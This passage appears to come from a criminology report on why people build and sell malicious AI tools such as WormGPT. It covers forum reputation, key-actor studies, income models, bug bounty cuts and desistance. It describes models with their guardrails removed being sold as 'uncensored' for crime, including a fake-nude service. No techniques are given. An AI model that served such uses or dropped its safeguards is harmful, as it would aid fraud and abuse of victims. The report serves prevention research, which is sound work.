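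A seller of malicious AI tools needs a good reputation even more than a learner does. The men said they came to trust people online by seeing their skill, checking their reputation scores and dealing with them over time. Three of them had travelled to meet online friends, and one had moved in with a friend from a game. Established sellers have spent years building a reputation under a false name, and they can't put it on a CV. A diversion programme that has them start again as juniors therefore asks them to give up their only credential.

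Forum members also give each other excuses. Sellers of booters call them "stressers" in public, as though customers were testing their own websites, but advertise them on forums as a way to attack others. According to ReliaQuest, a security company that monitors criminal forums, users often say they joined to do research or improve their skills and were drawn into crime later. The company says this may be true or a convenient defence.

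Sellers of malicious AI tools have an equivalent excuse, that the tool is merely "uncensored" and not "blackhat", meaning made for criminal hacking. WormGPT's seller changed his advertisements along these lines after the press took notice. This excuse is harder to answer than the one about stressers because people do use uncensored models for lawful purposes, mostly sexual role-play. A builder who never attacks anyone can also tell himself, and may half believe, that the customers are responsible for what they type.

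Some young people do not know that they are breaking the law. Davidson and Farr (2026), in *Pathways into and out of youth cybercrime*, draw on a large EU-funded study and interviews with convicted cybercriminals. They argue that risk, opportunity and a poor understanding of what is illegal online all shape the route into crime. A clear explanation of the law could be enough for a teenager who doesn't know it, but would do little for a seller who chose the word "uncensored" because he knew what the law forbids. Other offenders know the law but don't expect it to be enforced. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (2022), a review of research on cyber-dependent offenders, reports that their motives include the belief that punishment is unlikely and that other people find the behaviour acceptable.

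### How few members become serious sellers

Pastrana and colleagues studied more than ten years of Hackforums posts, covering about 572,000 accounts. They looked for "key actors", meaning members linked to crimes such as distributing malware or selling attacks. They found 49 in reports of arrests and prosecutions, and nine through the intelligence company Flashpoint. They then added people who had interacted closely with these members, as well as the makers and distributors of well-known malicious tools. They could match 113 of the 130 people on the final list to accounts in the data.

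That is about one account in 5,000. Many accounts hardly posted, so a fairer comparison leaves them out. A later part of the study did this and had 108 key actors among roughly 245,000 accounts, or about one in 2,300. The study must have missed many key actors, since not every seller gets arrested or becomes well known. But even if there were ten times as many, fewer than one in 100 members would be key actors.

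Hughes, Collier and Hutchings did similar work on MPGH, a forum for people who cheat at online games. It had over 478,000 members, of whom about 84,000 had posted more than five times. The researchers chose 84 key actors by hand and then used several statistical methods to predict another 49. Together they make up about one active member in 630. This looks higher than on Hackforums partly because the researchers included people who shared cheating tools, which may be legal, if they thought that the activity could lead to something worse.

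On Hackforums, the members who became key actors spent a lot of time in the marketplace and in general discussion of topics such as entertainment and politics, and they posted less about games as the years went by. On MPGH, where hacking was not the main subject, most key actors were not very active in the hacking section, but many stood out in general chat. One group of 55 heavy posters there, whose activity rose quickly and then settled at a lower but steady level, included 17 key actors. Socializing seems to be part of how people get drawn further into these forums.

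We should not make too much of how popular these people were. Both teams found some key actors by checking who talked to the ones they already had, and on MPGH they also started from threads with many posts and friendly replies, so their lists were bound to include popular and well-connected people. Even so, Pastrana and colleagues found a quieter group of 24, most of whom would have been easy to overlook. They started an average of 18 threads each, compared with 831 for the five busiest key actors.

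Police and youth workers cannot yet use such data to find future sellers early. Pastrana and colleagues tried to predict key actors from measures like how long members had been posting, which sections they used, and how many replies their threads received. Their main model identified 12 of the 108, with almost no false alarms. Another team's similar model on MPGH identified 31 per cent. Both teams mostly used members' whole histories on the forum, including the years after they had started selling, so the models are better at identifying established sellers than beginners.

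Pastrana and colleagues sorted the Hackforums accounts into 14 groups by behaviour. Two small groups, with 2,610 accounts between them, contained 53 of the 113 known key actors. Writing to everyone in these two groups would reach almost half of the known key actors, but 98 per cent of the recipients would not be known key actors. This is acceptable for an invitation to a security competition, but it would be a poor basis for visiting people at home.

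Hughes, Collier and Hutchings found 13 members of MPGH who were each connected to at least three key actors, and they think diverting such people might affect others around them. Diverting them might also let somebody else take their place in the conversation. Neither team tested this.

### Why newcomers still want other people

Hughes and colleagues studied posts collected up to July 2026 and did not find that newcomers had stopped using forums to learn, even though a chatbot can explain a hacking technique at any hour and, unlike forum members, will not make fun of a beginner. New users valued the friendships and sense of belonging as much as the knowledge. Some members resented the forum's own AI features. One wrote in late 2025 that he came to the forum for human interaction and could talk to a chatbot anywhere.

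Forum members particularly disliked people who posted long AI-written explanations of basic security ideas to collect reputation points. On forums mainly about coding, members looked for signs of AI-written programs and treated using AI as a betrayal of the craft. On fraud forums, nobody seemed to mind. Members there mostly discussed attracting victims, sales figures and productivity tips, and said hardly anything about the skill of hacking. A legal hacking club might appeal to members of the coding forums, but those on the fraud forums would want to know how much they could earn from it.

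The threads about malicious AI tools, which included requests for free copies and speculation, were often also social. Hughes and colleagues compare them to other ways beginners play the part of a hacker, such as installing Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools, or buying a trivial criminal service.

If newcomers come for company, a legal alternative has to offer company too. An online course can teach a 16-year-old the techniques, but it doesn't provide peers to impress. AI companies can do only so much, because better guardrails will not stop people from learning crime from each other. The finding also means that newcomers are still in places where a youth worker or a security professional could talk to them.

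But forums are a poor place to look for this, because someone who learned from a chatbot and never felt the need for a forum would leave no posts to read. Forum members complained of falling traffic, which they blamed partly on Google's AI summaries, and of an ageing membership that took little part. So the people who still post may be the ones who always cared most about the community. If some groups have moved to services like Discord, younger recruits may still be learning from each other where researchers and police see less of them.

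### Whom the research leaves out

Much of what we know comes from people who got caught. The National Crime Agency debriefed people it already knew about, Pastrana and colleagues got more names from news of arrests and prosecutions than from any other source, and Davidson and Farr interviewed people with convictions. Careful sellers are likely to be missing from all of these sources, as are people who sold one tool for a few months and then stopped. The people who stopped may be the easiest to divert because they had already lost interest.

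Interviews with hackers whom the police have not caught are rare. In *Interviewing cybercrime offenders*, Hutchings and Holt (2018) could draw on only six experienced researchers for advice on conducting interviews, and noted that interview-based research on technical crimes had fallen behind. Martineau and colleagues interviewed ten people after months of posting on forums to gain people's trust. They could not independently check what these anonymous men told them about their childhoods or crimes.

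The large surveys ask ordinary teenagers what they have done, so they mostly pick up minor intrusions by people who will never sell a tool. Some teenagers also exaggerate or hide what they have done. The data can also be old. Half of the studies in Savka's review used a survey from 2005 to 2007, before Hackforums became popular and long before chatbots could write code.

Most of this research also comes from a handful of countries. Of the 11 groups of young people in Wissink and colleagues' analysis of hacking, six were American, one each was Canadian, Australian, Chinese and South Korean, and one spanned 31 countries. Martineau and colleagues say that the main recent studies of how people enter cybercrime came from Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. The European Union is now funding a longer programme, listed in its CORDIS research database as CybercrimePathways, to study how people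 get into and out of crime, online and offline.

Russian-speaking forums matter a great deal to this trade, but we know much less about how people join them than about how people join English-speaking ones. WormGPT's seller advertised on one of them, Exploit. ReliaQuest quotes a member of another, XSS, who listed Exploit among the first Russian-language forums of the 2000s and said that they had raised "a whole generation of first-class specialists". Members of the older forums have some prestige, and sellers can prove their credibility elsewhere by linking to a long-standing profile. In these respects the forums seem much like the English-speaking ones, and some users ReliaQuest describes also told the usual story of joining out of curiosity and staying to commit crime. But this evidence consists of a few posts chosen by ReliaQuest, which sells protection against cybercriminals.

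Money may have played a larger part in the Russian-speaking scene from early on. The first forum on the XSS member's list, Carder Planet, was a market for stolen payment cards. If many recruits came to deal in cards and comparatively few to cheat at games, Hutchings's fraud path may describe them better than the hacking path. Martineau and colleagues interviewed people from former Soviet countries and South America, but their sample of ten men was too small to compare regions.

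Access to legal security work is also likely to differ by country. A young man in Manchester can apply to dozens of security companies from home, while someone equally skilled in a small town in Russia or Nigeria may know that such jobs exist but have no realistic way to get one. None of the pathway studies measured this difference, though it may explain better than childhood or self-control why one talented teenager becomes a security tester and another a seller on forums.

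Most of the builders of malicious AI tools whose locations we know live outside the countries that researchers have studied most. British and Dutch police run the diversion programmes that researchers know best, but they could have offered a place to only one of the four people Microsoft named in the Storm-2139 case.

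## What malicious tools earn and what legal security work pays

A builder who takes a legal job gives up the income from the malicious tool, so a diversion programme has to compete with that income. The programme has a better chance if the builder was earning almost nothing, provided there is a legal job to move into.

Economists have compared crime with lawful work in much the same way since Gary Becker's article *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A person weighs what the crime brings in, less its costs and the risk of punishment, against what honest work would bring. For a builder of malicious AI tools, crime is the better choice when

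*I* − *C* − *pF* + *S* > *q*(*W* + *R*)

*I* is what the tool earns in a year, and *C* is what the builder spends on servers, advertising and refunds. The chance that the police catch him is *p*, and *F* is the harm this would do him, in money. *S* is what the status and enjoyment are worth to him. For legal work, *W* is a year's pay, and *R* is the value of everything else about the job, such as colleagues he likes and a work history he can show the next employer. The chance that somebody hires him is *q*.

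Suppose a tool earns €30,000 a year and costs €3,000 to run. The builder thinks he has a 2 per cent chance of getting caught, which would cost him €200,000, and he values the fun and status at €3,000. Crime is then worth €26,000 a year to him. A legal job pays €20,000 and has other benefits worth €8,000, so if he is sure to get it, it is worth €2,000 more than crime. If he has only an even chance of getting it, and would otherwise earn nothing, it is worth €14,000, which is €12,000 less than crime. To make the job the better choice at those odds, the police would have to convince him that his chance of getting caught was more than 8 per cent. In this example, an introduction to an employer that made the job certain would do as much as a fourfold increase in his perceived risk of getting caught.

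The model works badly for teenagers. A fifteen-year-old can't take a full-time security job, so *q* is close to zero whatever the job market is like. He probably doesn't pay rent either, so €100 a month may seem like a lot of money. Most of the hackers Martineau and colleagues interviewed also didn't remember deciding to become criminals, so they may never have compared their options.

Adults often have the wrong numbers in mind. Few sellers know their real chance of arrest, and many people on forums exaggerate their earnings to sell a method. In a 2023 thread that Hughes and colleagues reproduce, one member guessed that if 5,000 people copied a popular scheme for making money from AI-generated influencers, 4,995 would fail. Another said that a few of those who fail go on to pose as successful gurus. A newcomer who reads only the gurus will overestimate *I* by a lot.

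*S* also changes over time. Launching a tool is more exciting than answering complaints from customers who can't get it to work, so a builder who would refuse a legal job in his first month might accept it a year later.

People can also do legitimate work or study while selling malicious tools. WormGPT's seller finished a degree while he was selling malware, and forum members who said AI had helped them program were mostly talking about their day jobs or harmless hobby projects. A legal job takes up time and gives a person more to lose, but it does not necessarily stop them from selling.

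### What WormGPT may have earned

WormGPT is useful for putting numbers into the model because its seller, Last, gave both prices and a customer count. All the figures are his claims. PC Gamer's *'ChatGPT's evil twin' WormGPT is devoid of morals* gives the early price as €60 a month. The Krebs on Security article gives later figures of €500 to €5,000 for a licence, about 200 paying customers and a 30 to 35 per cent share of the work.

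We don't know how he and the other coders divided the money, so we assume in the table that his share of the income matched his share of the work.

For comparison, average pay across all jobs in Portugal was about €1,500 a month in 2023, or €18,000 a year. A graduate's first security job there probably paid about that or slightly more, so €20,000 a year before tax is a reasonable guess.

| How the 200 customers paid | Total | Last's share | Equivalent in months of a €20,000 salary |
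|---|---|---|---|
| €60 each, for one month | €12,000 | €3,600–4,200 | 2–3 |
| €60 a month each, for six months | €72,000 | €21,600–25,200 | 13–15 |
| €500 each, for the cheapest licence | €100,000 | €30,000–35,000 | 18–21 |

The estimates differ by a factor of eight, so depending on how customers paid, WormGPT earned Last either a small side income or as much as the best job he could have hoped for at 23. If all 200 customers had bought the most expensive licence, sales would have totalled €1 million, but this is unlikely because someone with a business that size probably wouldn't close it over bad press.

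The lower figures seem more likely. The number of customers came from a man promoting his product, and WormGPT was on sale for only about half a year, so not all of them would have joined early enough to pay for six months. Some buyers paid and received nothing, as Lin and colleagues did when they tried to buy it. The figures also don't subtract costs, which were probably modest because GPT-J 6B is small enough to run on a single rented graphics card.

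Even the best row in the table covers only one good year. A salary continues into the next year and usually rises, while Last had to find something else to sell or someone to hire him. The table leaves out his other products, so his total illegal income was probably higher.

If Last was telling the truth when he said money was not his motive, *S* was large for him, and a programme offering only a salary would not have given him what he wanted.

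Customers pay much less for other malicious AI tools. Hughes and colleagues reproduce a 2023 advertisement from someone who, with three partners, had built a service that made fake nude pictures of women. A single picture cost $1, and 90 cost $75. At the bulk price, the four partners would have had to sell 7,200 pictures a month to earn $1,500 each, before costs. Hughes and colleagues suggest that researchers could track such prices over time to see how well guardrails work, since nobody would pay for what an ordinary chatbot does for free.

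### Why most underground sellers earn little

Economists who study cybercrime doubt that it pays as well as headlines about people making millions suggest, at least on open forums. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), the Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio argued that cheating keeps these markets poor. Criminals were advertising stolen bank details for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. Herley and Florêncio reasoned that anyone who could empty an account would not sell it so cheaply, and concluded that most of the goods were hard to turn into money or did not exist.

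Herley and Florêncio's argument builds on an old idea about used cars. Suppose a working crime chatbot is worth €90 to a buyer, but one seller in three is a fraud. A sensible buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most €60. Some honest sellers then leave because they get only two-thirds of what their product is worth, which raises the share of frauds and lowers offers further. Herley and Florêncio call the loss a tax that cheats impose on every deal. Criminals who have something valuable avoid it by working with partners they already trust, which leaves the open market to beginners and the people who swindle them.

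In an earlier paper, *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008), the same researchers compared phishing to a fishing ground open to anyone, where boats keep arriving until the average crew earns no more than it could on land. Phishing takes little skill, so the researchers expected the average phisher to earn what a low-skilled person earns elsewhere.

Malicious AI tools are easy to set up, and some people give them away. If entry stays this easy, the average seller's income should fall towards what they could earn in lawful work. In theory, when legal work gets worse, more people start selling and each of them earns less, so low criminal earnings don't guarantee that few people will try.

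Hughes and colleagues describe a similar pattern in forum posts. Criminal start-ups have no investors to fund them through a bad year and no courts to protect them from rivals, so most experiments fail early. Some schemes do work, such as mass-producing e-books with ChatGPT, but schemes of this kind often bring in only a few hundred dollars a week and still require a lot of manual copying, pasting and editing. When revenue per website fell, partly because Google's AI summaries kept visitors away, people used AI to make more websites. Hughes and colleagues call this saturation, meaning that each extra seller or product reduces what the others earn.

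The work is also dull. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2021), by Ben Collier, Richard Clayton, Alice Hutchings and Daniel Thomas, studied the people who keep criminal services running. According to Hughes and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that article, the change from hacking alone to renting out services left many of these workers underpaid, bored and overworked. Someone who rents out a crime chatbot has much the same job, and he can't hire a support company to do it.

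Private groups may earn far more, and some ransomware gangs certainly have. Herley and Florêncio's theory predicts this, since the good earners stay off the open market. But sellers of malicious AI tools advertise to strangers, so the evidence about open markets applies to most of them.

### Security jobs in 2026

Legal security work pays well for people who can get it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of information security analysts at about $125,000 in May 2024, and the lowest-paid tenth earned less than about $70,000. Hardly anyone who rents out a chatbot for €60 a month makes that much. According to Hughes and colleagues, a booming technology industry has often drawn skilled people out of the underground without any programme to divert them.

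Legal security jobs may now be drawing fewer skilled people away from malicious work. US cybersecurity job postings fell by about 26% in the period to September 2026, with an especially large drop in advertisements for senior managers, according to the recruitment company CyberSN. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports CyberSN's figures, and *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow* (Curry, 2026) covers the same fall.

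Another count, by an industry group called the AI Workforce Consortium, found that job advertisements in the G7 countries grew by 65 per cent for senior-titled security roles and 5.9 per cent for junior ones, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). The G7 includes the United States, so it is hard to see how both counts can be right about the overall direction. They may cover different periods or define a security job differently, and both measure advertisements, not people hired.

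Several reports attribute the shortage of junior openings to AI. Much junior security work involves sorting through automatic alerts to find the few that matter, and software can increasingly do this. Kervin (2026), in *More cyber jobs, fewer ways in for new talent*, adds that lean teams and longer job descriptions leave fewer of the roles where careers used to start. *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026), from the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reports a similar trend.

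The evidence that beginners have suffered most is not very strong, though. CyberSN's figures show a particularly big fall at the top. *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by the security company Barracuda that found cuts at both levels. Junior job advertisements in the G7 grew, if slowly. Still, competing with experienced people who have just lost their jobs puts beginners in a bad position even if the number of junior jobs stays the same.

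The consortium also found that 28.5 per cent of G7 security job advertisements asked for AI skills, up from 14.2 per cent a year earlier. In a Cisco survey, 49 per cent of respondents said they struggled to find junior candidates with hands-on experience of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). A person who has altered an open-weight model and kept it running for paying customers has some of that experience, but he can't easily tell an employer where he got it. A programme that let him show the same skill on a lawful project might help him more than a basic security course.

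For a diversion programme, the weaker job market mostly lowers *q*. Salaries for those who get jobs may be as good as ever, but a company with plenty of graduates to choose from has less reason to risk hiring someone with a criminal past.

### Bug bounties and the flood of AI reports

Bug bounties are an alternative for someone who can't get hired, because a hunter needs no degree or interview and many programmes pay people in other countries. But the earnings have always been very unequal. HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), from the largest company that runs bounties for others, put hackers' earnings on its platform at $40 million in 2020 and more than $100 million in total. Nine hackers had earned over $1 million each, so at least 9 per cent of the money had gone to nine people. The report also said that much of the community was still exploring and learning. HackerOne publicised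 the millionaires to attract new hunters, and a teenager who read about them would have had little idea what an ordinary hunter earned.

AI has since made flaws much easier to find. In *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, HackerOne executives Aggarwal and Singh report that submissions to the platform grew by about 76 per cent in the year to March 2026. The share of useful reports stayed about the same, so people were finding many more real flaws. Meanwhile, the number of flaws companies fixed each month fell by about 46 per cent, and the backlog of confirmed but unfixed ones grew more than 21-fold.

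If the number of valid reports rises by 76 per cent and companies spend the same total on bounties, the average payment falls by 43 per cent. This is only an illustration, since some budgets have grown. But companies have little reason to pay outsiders to find more flaws when they can't fix the ones they already know about.

Other organisations have had much more trouble with junk reports. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a rival platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or of low quality (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*). The makers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had already ended their paid bounties in January for the same reason, and the software company Nextcloud paused its programme in April. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty programme for open-source software.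 Google called the vast majority of the automated reports invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). One of Google's own AI agents had meanwhile found more than 500 flaws of a single common type in the company's web apps.

The different accounts may all be accurate. HackerOne's data cover thousands of reports to paying clients, while Google and curl were describing programmes for open-source code, which anyone can give to a chatbot. HackerOne also sells a service that checks reports, so it gains from persuading clients that the surge in reports includes real problems.

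An opinion piece on Bugcrowd's blog points out that each bug bounty programme that closes leaves fewer targets, and that people who have to read hundreds of bad reports become suspicious of good ones. Both effects hurt honest newcomers. The piece adds that curl had paid out $86,000 for 78 confirmed flaws, or about $1,100 each. A programmer who could find one a month would have had a useful second income but not a living.

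The Internet Bug Bounty has cut its rates the most sharply. HackerOne runs the program, with funding from several technology companies, to reward people who find flaws in widely used open-source software. It had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, or little more than $100,000 a year for all its bug hunters together. HackerOne paused new submissions in spring 2026 and cut the rewards in May. GitHub, where programmers share code, followed in July with separate rates for the public and for researchers it invites.

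| Severity of the flaw | Internet Bug Bounty, old rate | Internet Bug Bounty, from May 2026 | GitHub, open to anyone | GitHub, by invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $9,250 | $2,257 | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |
| High | $4,429 | $1,009 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | $1,843 | $297 | $2,000 | $7,500 |

The Internet Bug Bounty cut its payment for medium flaws by 84 per cent and for critical ones by 76 per cent, so payments fell most steeply for the flaws a less experienced hunter might find. Earning $24,000 a year from medium flaws took about 13 of them at the old rate and would now take about 81. The programme pays $68 for a low-severity flaw. *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* (Lyons, 2026) describes a hunter who reported a medium flaw months before the change but was later paid at the reduced rate.

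A forum sale pays within the hour, while a bounty may pay months later or pay less than the hunter expected. That delay matters a lot to someone who starts selling because his family is short of money, as Last says he did.

GitHub (2026) says it wants to reward better reports, not more of them, and it kept the old terms for reports already submitted. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) calculates that the public rates fell by at least half at every level. To qualify for the higher invited rates, a researcher must find one critical flaw, two high ones, four medium ones or seven low ones. Seven low flaws earn a beginner $1,750, compared with $7,000 at the invited rate. Beginners without a track record on HackerOne can also send only a limited number of reports, starting with up to four. This limit is a sensible way to keep out people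 who paste in chatbot output, and newcomers can still take part, but it gives them fewer chances to learn by trial and error.

In mid-September, Intel replaced bug bounties of $500 to $100,000 with a scheme that offers public credit but no money, according to Antipov (2026) in *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty* ("AI has destroyed bug bounties"), on the Russian news site SecurityLab. Antipov blames AI in the headline but writes that Intel gave no reason. Twenty-five reports had still arrived by the end of the month, which suggests that some people will look for flaws for the credit alone. Credit under a real name is useful to someone who wants a security job, but it provides no income.

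The largest bug bounties are still rising. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025, up from $7.5 million in 2021. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy* reports that Google has raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million while reducing standard rewards for its Chrome browser. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says the market will pay more for complex flaws and less for simple ones that AI can handle.

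*Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* reports that AI tools also let experienced human hunters work faster and make it easier for others to start. A talented newcomer with a good model might therefore get further in 2026 than one without it did in 2020. But everyone else can use the same model, and it will probably find the same flaws for many of them. Most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, so knowing how to use the model is not enough.

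### Freelance work and falling software prices

Few builders of malicious AI tools are experts at finding security flaws. Their work is mostly ordinary web development and customer service, so the closest legal equivalent for many of them is freelance programming, and that market seems to be in worse shape than security.

Hughes and colleagues found that anxiety about losing programming work to AI grew on underground forums from mid-2025. Late that year, one member said freelance web development no longer provided a viable income because so many people were using AI to build a few projects and advertising themselves as experienced professionals. Another replied that good developers could still find clients if they had a record of trustworthy work and could sell themselves.

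The posts from the first half of 2026 are gloomier. Many members reported that software prices were falling and freelance work was becoming scarce. In a typical thread about personal finances, people mentioned taking low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income from fraud. Others announced programs they had finished with AI's help, then complained that nobody would pay for them.

These posts come from people with a reason to complain, and successful freelancers have less cause to discuss money on a crime forum. Nobody has measured the members' incomes. But the complaints are what we would expect when AI lets many more people produce the same simple software, and the people complaining have some experience of both legal and illegal work.

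The effect on the number of builders is less clear. Falling prices reduce *W*, which makes crime more attractive, but they also reduce *I*, because underground sellers face the same new competitors. The detail about manual work suggests that fraud was not paying enough to live on either. If both incomes fall, the choice may depend more on status, friends and fear of arrest.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's most important effect on cybercrime may be that layoffs and a poor job market push skilled developers who are not yet on the forums into fraud and other crime. They have not counted any such newcomers. If this happens, the newcomers will be adults with rent to pay who have done legitimate work and would gladly return to it. Prevention programmes were designed for young gamers, and a lecture on computer law would be of little use to these adults.

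### Where the gap is widest

Crime looks most attractive to skilled people in countries where wages are low, because forum customers pay the same price wherever the seller lives. If Last did earn €30,000 to €35,000 from WormGPT, that was over a year and a half of a junior salary in Portugal, but it would have been about half a year's pay for an analyst near the bottom of the US pay scale.

Bug bounties ought to narrow this gap because they also pay the same everywhere. A $2,000 reward from GitHub is several months' wages in many countries. The 2026 cuts therefore do the most damage where bounties were the best substitute for missing local jobs. A hunter in Lagos who loses $1,500 on a report may no longer have a reason to look for bugs, while the same loss is a few days' pay for a hunter in London.

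For the most skilled people, legal security work pays nearly as much as malicious tools, or more. Someone who can find an Android flaw worth $1.5 million doesn't need to sell subscriptions to a malicious chatbot. The gap in favor of malicious tools is widest for people with modest programming skills and no qualifications, who can set up a service but would struggle to find a flaw that AI tools have missed. They are also the people most able to build a simple malicious AI tool, so diversion has the least to offer some of its most likely candidates.

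Some people have almost no legal market for their security skills. American sanctions largely prevent US companies from hiring or paying people in Iran, where "Fiz" from the Storm-2139 case seems to be a student.

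## Why people stop

Many young people who hack illegally give it up without help from the police or a programme. Hutchings expects most of them to stop fairly early, once they have a career or a relationship to think about. Nobody has studied how builders of malicious AI tools stop, so the evidence comes from hackers, malware writers and people who ran botnets or attack-for-hire services.

### Explanations of desistance

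The simplest explanation is that people become less impulsive and less interested in thrills as they age. If this is the main reason people stop, a sixteen-year-old hacker will probably stop by his mid-twenties with or without a programme, which can at best limit the damage until then. Ageing is much less likely to stop a developer who starts selling malicious tools at 35 after losing his job.

According to rational choice theory, which also underlies the previous section's comparison of criminal and legal income, people stop committing crime when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. On this view, a seller may start again if the benefits come to outweigh the drawbacks.

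Other criminologists think people stop after they begin to see themselves differently. A seller might decide he is a security researcher, or be frightened by what he is becoming. If so, his view of himself should change before his circumstances do, and the change should last even when he gets a tempting offer. Someone who still thinks of himself as a criminal hacker might use a legitimate job to pay his rent while he goes on selling.

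New ties may also lead people to stop. A job, a partner or a new group of friends takes up time and gives a person something to lose, so offending should fall after the job or relationship begins. Or people may get bored or worn out. In that case, they should drift away without any obvious event, and those who keep a service running for customers should tire of it sooner than those who hack for fun.

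To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what happened first. Anderson and McNeill (2019), in *Desistance and Cognitive Transformations*, call for better evidence on the order of life events and changes in thinking. Skardhamar and Savolainen (2014) examined this order for 783 Norwegian men with repeated offences who had found stable jobs. Most had stopped offending before the job began. Fewer than 2 per cent were still offending when they started work and offended much less afterwards. These men were mostly not hackers, but the result is a reason to doubt that job placements cause desistance, because employers may mainly be hiring people who have already stopped.

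The explanations also overlap. A 22-year-old man who starts spending his evenings with a new girlfriend is older, has a new social bond and gives up more for each hour he spends online, so age, social bonds and rational choice could each explain why he stops. Rational choice theory is especially hard to disprove, because almost anything that leads a person to stop can be described afterwards as having made crime less worthwhile.

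The right explanation may also differ between groups. Farrall and Shapland (2022), in *Do the reasons why people desist from crime vary by age*, noted that researchers had left this question largely unexplored, despite three decades of rapid progress in studying desistance.

### What former hackers report

Loggen and colleagues concluded that people stop because of a cost-benefit analysis and because they mature, but described research on why people start and stop as underdeveloped. Their conclusion may partly reflect the questions researchers had asked. *Moving AFK* ("away from keyboard"), a conference talk by Anderson, Horgan and Collier (2022), points out that hardly anyone had studied how hackers stop except through rational choice theory.

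Hutchings's evidence on why people stop is thin, because only two of the seven offenders she interviewed said they had stopped. She also interviewed 15 Australian police officers and used documents from 54 court cases. Offenders thought they were unlikely to get caught, so the drawbacks that mattered to them were mostly social. Hours online interfered with work and relationships, and some people felt guilty or no longer found hacking exciting. One man said, "Nothing really happened that I thought I'd better stop doing this," but he had moved to a city where he saw more of his girlfriend and friends.

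His story fits an older theory by the sociologist David Matza, who thought that most young offenders are not committed to crime and drift in and out of it. This helps a police force with a small budget, because some offenders may stop without police intervention. They may also start again, and Hutchings allows for this in her theory.

She also argues that hackers and fraudsters start differently but stop in the same way. But when they stop, fraudsters mainly lose money, which some of them need for drugs or gambling, while hackers also lose excitement and status.

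The former hackers in *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* stopped either because the authorities caught them or because they began to worry about their future and decided to use their skills lawfully. In *Hacker journeys*, Machande, Joinson and Smith (2025) interviewed seven former hackers, all still working in IT, who said hacking had at first been a kind of game. Moving into legal work seemed to involve forming close relationships and no longer treating hacking as a game.

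That last finding fits poorly with theories based on street crime, in which stopping often means leaving an old way of life behind. A hacker who stops offending can do nearly the same work as before if the system's owner agrees, whereas a reformed burglar has little use for his skill with locks. Anderson, Horgan and Collier (2024), in *I just want to live a normal life filled with interesting problems*, make a similar point from the life stories of five people. Companies pay well for skills that courts punish people for using, and former hackers have to reconcile the different identities they have presented online, offline and to different audiences.

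A builder of malicious AI tools could find it easier to leave because he can go on running language models. Relapse could also be easier, because he keeps the skills and perhaps the contacts, and could put a new tool on sale within days.

These four groups of interviewees include at most 24 people who had stopped, counting every man in *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* as a former hacker. The research has also been cheap. Edinburgh Napier University lists a budget of £9,321 for the project by Anderson and her colleagues, and one of its main aims was to test ways of finding people to interview.

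### Marcus Hutchins

Marcus Hutchins, a British programmer, told his story in SecurityWeek's interview series *Hacker Conversations*. He got his first computer at 13 and taught himself several programming languages while his schoolwork suffered. He described himself as a boy with too many skills in one area and "no productive outlet for them". He joined criminal forums, sold software to hackers, and became the malware developer for a criminal group. In 2013 he also started MalwareTech, an anonymous blog about how malware works, which both criminals and security professionals read.

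Hutchins said he had avoided thinking about what buyers did with his code. Then he got to know some of the groups that used it and saw the harm. "I decided to cut ties and look for a legitimate job," he said. In 2016 a security company in Los Angeles hired him. In May 2017 he stopped the spread of WannaCry, a ransomware attack on more than 200,000 computers, by registering a web address he found in its code. The FBI arrested him three months later for malware he had written years before. He pleaded guilty to two charges, and the judge gave him a year of supervision.

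By his account, he wanted to stop before he had the job, and the arrest came last. He has reasons to tell it this way, but some independent reporting supports him. Krebs on Security spent over three weeks after the arrest linking him to old forum accounts. The evidence suggested that he had started selling malware in his mid-teens, then had a change of heart and tried hard to leave it behind.

This order of events fits a change of identity well, although he was also in his early twenties, when many people stop anyway. The opportunity for legal work was not entirely new, because his blog had already introduced him to security professionals. When he wanted a job, he had something to show them, unlike a seller known only by a forum name.

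Seeing the harm mattered to Hutchins, and builders of some malicious AI tools can see it more easily than he could. A malware seller may never hear of the code again after selling it, but a builder who runs a chatbot on his own server can read what customers ask for. That may be partly why WormGPT's seller added guardrails, though the press was also writing about him by then.

Hutchins's arrest might discourage other people from leaving in the same way. SecurityWeek suggests that the publicity over WannaCry may have helped the FBI connect him to his blog. A seller who reads this may decide that staying anonymous is safer than taking a visible job under his real name. A diversion programme could remove some of that fear if prosecutors said in advance how they would treat old offences.

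### The authors of Mirai

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman were students or young programmers when they built Mirai in 2016, malware that took over hundreds of thousands of poorly protected devices, such as security cameras and home routers. The three used this botnet for denial-of-service attacks and rented parts of it to other criminals.

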